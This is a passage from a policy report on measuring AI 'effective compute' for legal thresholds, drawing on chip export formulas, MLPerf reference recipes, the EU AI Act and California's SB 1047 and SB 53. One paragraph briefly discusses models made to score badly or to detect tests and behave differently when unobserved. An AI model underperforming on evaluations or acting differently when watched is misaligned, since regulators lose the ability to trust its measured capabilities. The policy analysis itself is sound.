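Test materials also run out. Laboratories test vacuum cleaners on a standard Wilton carpet, which comes in batches. In late 2023 the current batch was nearly used up, and laboratories were due to test the next one to make sure that results would not shift. A custodian of test text would have to compare old and new batches far more often.

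### Export formulas, from MTOPS to chip density

For decades the United States has restricted exports of computers powerful enough to help with weapons design. In the 1990s it rated them by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters calculated CTP from a machine's design, without running a test. A 64-bit operation counted in full, and a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds of one. If the processors shared memory, the fastest counted in full and each of the others at 75%, so a machine with four processors of 1,000 MTOPS each had a CTP of 3,250.

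The threshold for selling to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia rose repeatedly:

| Announced | Threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The export-control limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, or about 1.7-fold a year on average. It stayed the same for almost four years, and then the government raised it five times in two and a half years. Ordinary machines were reaching the limit by 1999, when Apple ran a television advertisement joking that the government had classified its Power Mac G4 desktop as a weapon. A 1997 law had also slowed increases by requiring a 180-day wait for congressional review, which Congress later cut to 60 days.

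Raising the threshold didn't stop buyers from connecting many small computers, each below it, into one powerful cluster. Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office, concluded in December 2000 that the controls were ineffective.

In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), measured in weighted teraFLOPS (WT). One teraFLOPS is a trillion FLOP per second.

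APP = the sum, over all processors, of W × R

R is the processor's peak rate of 64-bit calculations. W is 0.9 for vector processors, a specialised kind found in some supercomputers, and 0.3 for others. The first threshold was 0.75 WT, which a machine built from non-vector processors reached at a peak of 2.5 teraFLOPS. The threshold has since risen to 70 WT.

APP was a poor guide to AI chips, because developers train models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second but only 9.7 trillion 64-bit ones, so even with the higher weight it scores 8.7 WT. The formula still worked as its designers intended, but the government had become interested in AI, which the formula didn't measure.

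US export rules issued in October 2022 multiplied a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's A100 performs up to 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992. A chip needed a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second.

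In October 2023 the government dropped the condition on data exchange. A score of 4,800, now called total processing performance (TPP), was enough on its own. To stop buyers from combining many small chips, the new rules also covered weaker chips with a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 could need a licence at quite a low density. Nvidia designed new products for these limits too:

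| Product for China | What the rule measured | Product | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Data exchange, gigabytes per second | 400 | 600 |
| GeForce RTX 4090 D | TPP | 4,707 | 4,800 |
| H20 | TPP | 2,368 | 2,400 |

The RTX 4090 D was 2% below its limit and the H20 was 1.3% below. Slowing a chip to comply is legitimate and is what the rule was meant to produce, but manufacturers reduce only what the formula counts. The H20 has about 15% of the TPP of Nvidia's H100 but faster memory, which matters a good deal when a trained model is answering users. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the chip's memory and data-exchange speeds, neither of which was in the 2023 formula. The government relaxed that position a few months later.

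### MLPerf's reference models

MLPerf Training, which MLCommons has run since 2018, measures how long a computer system takes to train a given model to a given quality. In its main division, the model and training method stay nearly the same while companies compete on hardware and software. AlgoPerf, from the same consortium, fixes the hardware and compares training methods. For each MLPerf benchmark, MLCommons publishes a reference implementation with the code, data and target quality, which is in effect a reference recipe. Dozens of companies and universities have run one.

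A competitor could make its hardware look faster by changing the method so that the model learns from fewer examples. To detect this, the organisers use reference convergence points. They train the reference implementation many times with a given batch size (the number of examples processed before each model update) and record how much data it needs to reach the target. If a competitor's runs need significantly less, the result is invalid.

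Here is an example with invented numbers. The reference needs 10.0 passes through the data on average over 20 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A competitor submits ten runs with the same spread. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

0.5 × √(1/20 + 1/10) = 0.19

If the competitor's average is 9.8 passes, the gap is about one standard error, which could easily be chance. At 9.4 passes the gap is about three standard errors, so the organisers would reject the result. A competitor that needs more data than the reference only makes its own time longer, so nobody has to check for that.

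An effective-compute reference would need this kind of check whenever somebody reproduces the recipe. A university that reran it and got a lower loss than the official curve might have better data or a lucky run, and the published spread between repeated runs would show which was plausible. Repeated runs of large models take a lot of compute, though, and MLPerf has required as few as three for its largest language-model benchmark, compared with ten for some smaller ones.

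MLCommons also replaces its reference models. It added a benchmark based on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in June 2023 and replaced it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in June 2025. BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018, was used from 2020 until November 2025, when Llama 3.1 8B replaced it. A time on the old benchmark can't be converted into a time on the new one. MLCommons has little need for such a conversion, because customers mostly compare machines within one round. But a regulator would need it to know whether a threshold set on the old reference still meant the same thing.

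MLPerf's large benchmarks cover only part of a training run, because competitors start from a partly trained model and stop when it reaches the target. In 2024 Nvidia completed the GPT-3 benchmark in 3.4 minutes on 11,616 H100s. Even at peak speed, these chips could have performed only about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP in that time, less than 1% of the roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. A partial run is enough to compare hardware, which runs at much the same speed at every stage of training, but a reference curve needs the loss at the end of a complete run.

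### What carries over to effective compute

A rating is easiest to maintain if the product provides the same service every year. A litre of refrigerator space at 4 °C is as useful now as it was in 1990, so electricity use per litre remains a meaningful measure. Predicting a fixed kind of text is nearly as stable, which is a good argument for using loss on base models. What people want from finished models changes much faster. Displays have a milder version of this problem. They have moved up the energy scale slowly, and the Commission thinks this is probably partly because buyers and manufacturers prefer larger and sharper screens. A display can become much better for its owner without getting a better grade, just as reasoning training can improve a model without lowering its loss.

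Once testers have the weights, measuring a loss is as cheap and repeatable as testing a refrigerator, and probably more so. However, on the invented curve used earlier, the 10% margin for refrigerators corresponds to an error of only about 0.008 in the loss.

The reference curve is expensive to measure, but energy labels suggest a cheaper approach. Nobody has to build a 1,500-litre reference refrigerator to grade a large one, because the Commission has fixed the coefficients of the formula by law. A regulator could likewise measure a scaling curve up to 10^23 FLOP, fit a formula and declare that it applies up to, say, 10^28. Every model would then have a definite rating, and the ranking would be right even if the curve was wrong at the top, because a lower loss would always give a higher figure. But the rating would be a legal index, so nobody could claim that the old method would really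 need 10^27 FLOP to match a given model, and multipliers calculated at different scales would no longer be comparable. That is probably acceptable for a threshold, and this approach would save most of the $43 million it would cost to measure the curve up to 10^25 FLOP.

The comparison with energy labels is weakest on speed of improvement. Energy consumption differs by a factor of 3 between the top of class F and the top of class A, and the Commission wants a scale to last at least ten years. If pre-training methods improve threefold a year, AI developers would cover that range in 12 months and improve 27-fold in the 36 months the Commission has for a review study. For grades of compute multipliers to last ten years at that rate, each would have to span a factor of about nine, compared with 1.25 for refrigerators.

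Unlike energy labels, effective compute doesn't need grades. It is an open-ended number with no top class to fill up, which removes part of the reason for rescaling. The test and the measured range of the curve still go out of date, and the two years after which MLPerf replaced a large reference model are a better guide to how soon than the energy label's ten. Waiting too long can also cause problems, as when officials left the export threshold unchanged for nearly four years and then had to change it five times in quick succession.

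The automatic trigger would suit reference models better than its timetable would. A rule could require a new reference when, for instance, 30% of the models tested in the past year have a lower loss than any reference run has reached. Testers would know that share without sales data because they would have measured every model themselves.

An authority can buy a refrigerator in a shop and test it without telling the manufacturer, but it can't do the same with the base model behind a commercial AI service, which isn't for sale. However, a regulator of leading AI models would have perhaps a few dozen to test, so it could test them all. Energy inspectors have to choose a few products out of two million and rely on the chance of being tested to discourage false declarations.

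The maker's incentive matters most, and here a compute threshold resembles export controls more than energy labels. A refrigerator maker wants a good grade because it helps sales, and the Commission's report cites a survey in which 75% of people said the label influences what they buy. Inspectors therefore need to look only for products that are worse than declared. A chip company selling to China wants a score just below the limit, and an AI developer near a threshold that brings extra duties would want the same. The AI regulator would therefore have to look for models that are better than declared.

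Chip makers can openly design chips to the export-control limit because a chip's peak speed follows from its design and engineers can check it. An AI developer could just as honestly stay under a limit by stopping a training run early, which would produce a weaker model. But the developer could also make a strong model score badly, whereas nobody can fake a chip's area that way. A ban on products that detect tests would make sense for AI models too, but it would be harder to enforce than it is for appliances. An inspector can put a refrigerator in an ordinary kitchen and read the meter, but there is usually no equally simple way to find out how an AI model performs when nobody is testing it.

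A refrigerator manufacturer must show customers the same official energy figure that it shows inspectors, and a similar rule for AI developers could reduce the problem. If developers had to advertise the effective-compute figure they gave the regulator, a low score would reduce their sales, at least among customers who pay for capability. The rule would help less with developers who don't sell their best models.

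## Who could maintain the reference, and under what law

The energy label has legal force because an EU regulation sets the formula and requires manufacturers to use it. No law does this for effective compute, though the EU's AI Act leaves some room for a standard measure, and an early version of a California bill came close to requiring one.

### What the EU's AI Act allows

Article 51 of the AI Act contains the 10^25 FLOP presumption, but it lets officials use indicators and benchmarks to establish high-impact capabilities too. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent, after weighing the criteria in Annex XIII. These include parameter count, training data, training compute, benchmark results and number of users.

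Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as after algorithmic improvements. The Commission does this by delegated act, a rule it makes under powers from the European Parliament and the Council, without a new law. *Recital 111* in the Act's preamble, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, adds that thresholds and benchmarks should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and risk.

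Effective compute could serve as an indicator under these provisions, but it probably could not replace the FLOP count. The presumption is based on the computation used to train a model, and the Commission can change the threshold but apparently not the quantity it applies to. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would therefore not trigger the presumption, even if its effective compute were 10^25. The Commission would have to assess its capabilities or designate it individually, and could use the effective-compute figure as evidence.

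The Act also doesn't settle which way the threshold should move. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, and their developers use more compute every year, which is a reason to raise it. Suppose algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year and leading developers' compute grows 4.5-fold. After three years, a threshold tied to a fixed capability would have fallen from 10^25 to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, while one tied to the leading models would have risen to about 9 × 10^26, roughly 2,500 times as high. A frozen reference recipe suits a fixed capability, but the Act's definition points to a reference model that the regulator replaces as the leading models improve.

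The Commission could also standardise the divisor of the compute multiplier. Article 53(5), reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, lets the Commission set measurement and calculation methods by delegated act, so that developers' documentation is comparable and verifiable. It could use this power to turn its guidelines on counting FLOP into binding rules.

The Commission has so far left the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission's *Article 51* shows no amendment in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission planned to brief governments that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and wanted to give developers a way to rebut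 the presumption. An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but put work on the systemic-risk criteria among the items to set aside, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the coming months.

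Even a willing Commission would struggle to issue a delegated act every six months, the interval that Hobbhahn and colleagues recommended for their basket of benchmarks. Under Article 97, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three, so an edition could be out of date by the time it took effect. A single delegated act might avoid this by fixing the procedure, including the recipe, the kind of test text and the rule for choosing a reference model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could then publish the figures.

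### California's equivalence clause

Senate Bill 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have imposed safety duties on developers of "covered models". According to a summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early definition included any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on commonly used benchmarks. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the LessWrong forum, the second group would be compared with models trained on that much compute as of 2024.

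This amounted to a threshold in effective compute, with the methods of 2024 as the reference. But the drafters specified no reference curve, test set or reference model, so developers would have had to choose the benchmarks themselves. They would also have had to extrapolate from smaller models, because no developer had publicly reported a model of that size when the legislature debated the bill.

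Wiener dropped the clause after the Senate had passed the bill. By 3 July 2024, the bill defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi thought the change severely weakened the bill, and blamed industry lobbyists and exaggerated claims about the bill.

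The clause's critics had a case, because it would have covered cheaper and cheaper models. Foley & Lardner estimated that training with 10^26 FLOP cost about $100 million. If methods improved threefold a year, matching the 2024 standard would cost about $11 million by 2026. At the 16-fold yearly rate that the MIRI team estimated for developers who are catching up, it would cost about $400,000. Start-ups and universities could then have fallen under rules written for the largest companies.

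The new definition had the opposite fault, because it would have exempted models with more effective compute each year. Computing performance per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year, so by 2026 a developer could use about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP without spending $100 million. With methods nine times as efficient as those of 2024, its model would have about 15 times the effective compute of the largest model the bill would have exempted that year.

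The California Legislature amended the bill ten times, according to the history in *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), and different versions made different bodies responsible for updating the definition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments that would have let a new Frontier Model Division update it from 2027 and required developers to get third-party audits from 2028. In August the bill's author removed the division because stakeholders worried about "excessive institutional overhead", according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. A late text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* gave the job to the existing Government Operations Agency, which would have issued new regulations every year with the approval of a separate board.

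Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his objections was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The clause Wiener had given up would have covered some of the smaller models.

### SB 53's yearly review

After the veto, Newsom convened experts to propose a framework for regulating frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis of the next bill, SB 53. SB 53 became law in September 2025. It defines a frontier model by raw compute alone, more than 10^26 FLOP including fine-tuning and other later modifications, and has no equivalence clause. Its strictest requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

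By 1 January 2027, and each year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will apply to them, how simple this is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify it.

Effective compute does poorly on the timing criterion, because a developer can only forecast the loss before training. It also does poorly on simplicity, at least until somebody publishes a standard. It could be easier than raw compute for outsiders to verify, because anyone with the test set and sufficient access to the model could check the figure, whereas checking a FLOP count requires the developer's own records.

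The department can only make recommendations, so the legislature would have to pass a new law for each change. The department could use a yearly review like this to tell legislators that a definition is out of date, but not to keep a reference current.

### Who can run a test on a closed model

The EU has the strongest powers of access. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their availability and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) contains the details. It entered into force on 10 August (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). The Commission may ask for the weights, the source code and the machines that host the model. It may also ask to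 inspect and modify the system's state while using it, and to have every level of access that the developer's employees have.

That would be enough to measure loss. The Commission can also order a developer to switch off any logging of the tests, which would help a custodian keep its questions secret. ARC Prize, by contrast, has to accept that its semi-private tasks may leak from companies' servers.

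It is less clear whether the Commission could demand the base model, which companies often don't release. The regulation refers to the elements of "the general-purpose AI model concerned" that the evaluation needs. A developer could argue that an unreleased earlier version is a different model. The Commission could answer that it can't properly assess the released model without the earlier one, but no court has decided the point.

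A more serious limit is the grounds on which the AI Office may evaluate a model. Article 92 allows an evaluation when the developer's information is not enough to show whether the model complies with the Act, or to investigate the risks of a model already classified as posing systemic risk. An efficient model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP usually isn't in that class, although finding such models is a main purpose of measuring effective compute. The Scientific Panel can get round this by issuing a formal alert when it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. The Commission can then designate the model as posing systemic risk. Benchmarks run through a public interface could give the panel the grounds it needs for suspicion.

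The AI Office used its new powers to send its first binding requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. As far as is publicly known, it has not yet demanded access to a model. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, along with guidelines on how external evaluation should work. Ten companies are few enough to test routinely. However, the office prefers to start with talks and expects to use formal powers if talks are not enough, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

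American arrangements depend much more on the developers' consent. CAISI tests closed models under agreements with the companies. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but does not give those assessors the right to run tests. In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could check a company's controls without measuring a model's loss.

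Under these arrangements, a university or non-profit can therefore run a reference test on a closed model only if the developer agrees or the Commission appoints it as an independent expert.

### What a government maintainer would need

Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark made the general case for public measurement in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They argued that ordinary rule-making couldn't keep pace with AI, so governments should invest in measuring the capabilities and effects of AI systems. This would help officials notice threats earlier and make better-informed decisions. Governments could start with small pilot projects. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, whose systems would be among those measured. His proposal would have put such companies under more scrutiny, so his role there is hardly a reason to discount it.

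CAISI has about $15 million a year. A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it, or $26 million a year for a limited version. The White House asked Congress to give CAISI $27 million for 2027.

Even the larger budget probably wouldn't cover a public reference. The institute sets compute at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or about $5.7 million a year. At the rental prices used earlier, a reference curve up to 10^24 FLOP would cost about $4.3 million, and one up to 10^25 would cost $43 million. The budget also includes few staff for tests of general capability, because the institute thinks industry already does these well. The institute assumes that finished tests can run for many years before they need major updates, which seems optimistic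 because the hardest tier of FrontierMath stayed useful for about 14 months.

CAISI's mandate is also less secure than a long-running reference would need. The government founded CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the commerce secretary narrowed its focus to national security and foreign models. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that Congress should write CAISI into law to protect its mission from political turnover. According to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

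The EU AI Office has a firmer legal basis but few staff. In the spring of 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The trade publication Forkast later put total staff at about 165. The July amendments to the AI Act added to the office's workload by making it the sole supervisor of some AI systems, including those built into very large online platforms, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compares the office's €46.5 million in funding with the £100 million the UK's institute started with. The British government also freed its institute from much of the usual bureaucracy, which made hiring easier.

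The Scientific Panel could supply expertise. According to the European Commission, its 60 members serve renewable 24-month terms, and their tasks include advising on how to classify and evaluate models. Compute measurement is among their listed fields, and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the 2025 study on a basket of benchmarks, is a member. But most members have jobs in academia, so they could review a reference but hardly maintain one.

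The Joint Research Centre may be better suited to the daily work. Its laboratory in Geel, Belgium, already produces certified reference materials, which are samples with precisely known properties that other laboratories use to calibrate their instruments. NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, sells more than a thousand such materials, including peanut butter with certified levels of fat and vitamins. Both institutions know how to replace a batch while keeping new measurements comparable with old ones, which is also the main difficulty in maintaining test text.

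### Companies, non-profits and standards bodies

Bodies outside government have done most of the relevant work so far, but they lack legal powers and often have ties to the developers.

| Candidate | Legal role | Access to closed models | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, with the Scientific Panel and Joint Research Centre | Enforces the AI Act | Can demand weights | Independent of developers, but part of a political body | Slow to change the law, faster if it only publishes figures |
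| CAISI | Government testing, no power to compel | By agreement | Depends on the administration | Evaluates new models quickly |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government research, no power to compel | By agreement | Part of a government department | Quick, with fewer hiring constraints |
| MLCommons | None | Companies run the tests themselves | Members include companies it measures | Replaced its large reference model after two years |
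| Epoch AI | None | Public interfaces, or by agreement | Has taken money from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Updates its index continually |
| Frontier Model Forum | None | Through its members | Developers are its members | Can agree on definitions quickly |
| ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC | The AI Act can give their European standards legal effect | None | Company employees do much of the drafting | Usually takes years |

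MLCommons has the most useful experience, because it already publishes reference recipes and checks whether others can reproduce them. Epoch AI has the best record of keeping a capability index current. Either could work for the Commission, but the rules for independent experts would complicate this. The Commission must consider any contracts that an expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared ownership or staff. It must also consider previous appointments to evaluate models on its behalf, and a body that ran the reference test every six months would accumulate many of these.

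Formal standards bodies are too slow to maintain the figures. ISO typically takes about three years to write a standard. CEN-CENELEC, which develops European standards, missed the April 2025 deadline for standards meant to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. These bodies could still write a lasting standard for the method, including how to calculate bits per byte, how many runs a reference curve needs and how a laboratory should report its uncertainty.

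A secret test set couldn't be part of such a standard, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024, in a case about toy safety, that the public interest requires access to the European standards that support EU laws. The standard would instead have to describe how a custodian selects and protects the test text.

A standards body could define the method, the Joint Research Centre or NIST could keep the recipe and the test text, and MLCommons or a university could reproduce the curve. The AI Office would then only need to measure the models and apply the result.

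### Trade secrets

Developers would object most strongly to handing over their weights, because anyone who copied them could run the model without paying for its training. The EU's rules require appointed experts to keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols, and the Commission must check their security before appointing them. The tests could also run on the developer's own machines, which would avoid making another copy of the weights.

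Publishing the results creates a separate problem, because a compute multiplier shows competitors how efficient a company's methods are. The regulator could publish effective compute and keep the raw FLOP count confidential. It could also round the result, perhaps to the nearest factor of three, which would be precise enough for most purposes. Even then, a competitor who could estimate a developer's spending on chips could work out a rough multiplier.

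If a reference model belongs to a company, a dispute could expose that company's secrets. Suppose the Commission tried to fine a developer for ignoring its duties, and the developer replied that its model was weaker than the reference model. To contest the comparison, the developer would want to see how the Commission had tested the rival's model. Under the new rules, the developer would get only a redacted file. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts could see the rest, though the Commission can withhold documents even from them in exceptional cases. If the reference recipe were public, the developer could rerun the reference side of the comparison without needing anyone's secrets.

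### Capture

Companies have reasons to influence every choice in how effective compute is measured. A developer whose model is good at code would want less code in the test, so that its measured effective compute stayed under the threshold. Most of the people who understand these choices work for the developers or recently did. The Commission excludes employees and contractors of AI providers from the Scientific Panel and requires members to declare their interests.

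Governments have their own interests. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold partly to help local companies, and a US administration that wanted to show a lead over China might prefer tests on which US models do well. CAISI's instructions to evaluate Chinese models give it a reason to measure the gap, but also make its choice of tests politically sensitive.

Publishing the recipe and old editions of the test doesn't prevent lobbying but lets outsiders see its effect. If a new edition moved one company's model below the threshold, a university could rerun the old edition on any open model and find out whether the change was reasonable, which it couldn't do with a private index.

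### Spreading efficient methods

The reference training recipe has to stay fixed, but it doesn't have to be efficient. A government therefore wouldn't need to publish a good recipe, which would teach people to train models with less compute, including people the thresholds exist to restrain. The Allen Institute for AI and others have already published complete recipes, and a regulator who adopted one of them would reveal little that was new.

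An old recipe's curve costs more to extend. A regulator could accept this cost, or declare by law that the formula holds beyond the measured range, as the EU does for refrigerators. Publishing new reference recipes every year or two would be riskier if each one included the latest improvements, so the regulator should use only methods that developers have already made public.

### Courts and a moving number

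A company that risks a large fine needs to know what the law requires, and a threshold that depends on a test, a reference model and a yearly revision is harder to plan for than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by applying the edition of the reference in force when a training run began and announcing each new edition several months ahead.

Courts already accept some legal figures that change over time. US federal income tax brackets change every year with a price index that government statisticians calculate. Taxpayers can't easily recalculate the index, but its method is public and the statisticians have no stake in any one person's tax bill. Price indices usually change by a few per cent a year, but replacing a reference model could change which companies the law covers, so a court would probably examine the replacement more closely.

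EU judges generally leave the Commission wide discretion over technical questions, but they check whether its method fits the words of the law. Dyson won its case because the vacuum-cleaner test didn't measure consumption during use. A developer could similarly argue that loss on a base model doesn't measure high-impact capabilities. The Commission could answer this more easily if it used loss only to decide which models to examine, and relied on capability tests for the legal classification. Developers above the FLOP threshold can already argue, under Article 52, that their model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. A low score on a public reference would be useful evidence for them too.

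Who maintains the reference also affects whether a law can refer to it. State courts in the US have struck down laws that automatically adopted a private body's future publications, because this in effect delegated legislative power. EU case law since 1958 has likewise limited the transfer of discretionary powers to outside bodies. A statute could safely name a dated edition of an MLCommons recipe or of Epoch AI's index, but an official would have to approve each later edition before it applied.
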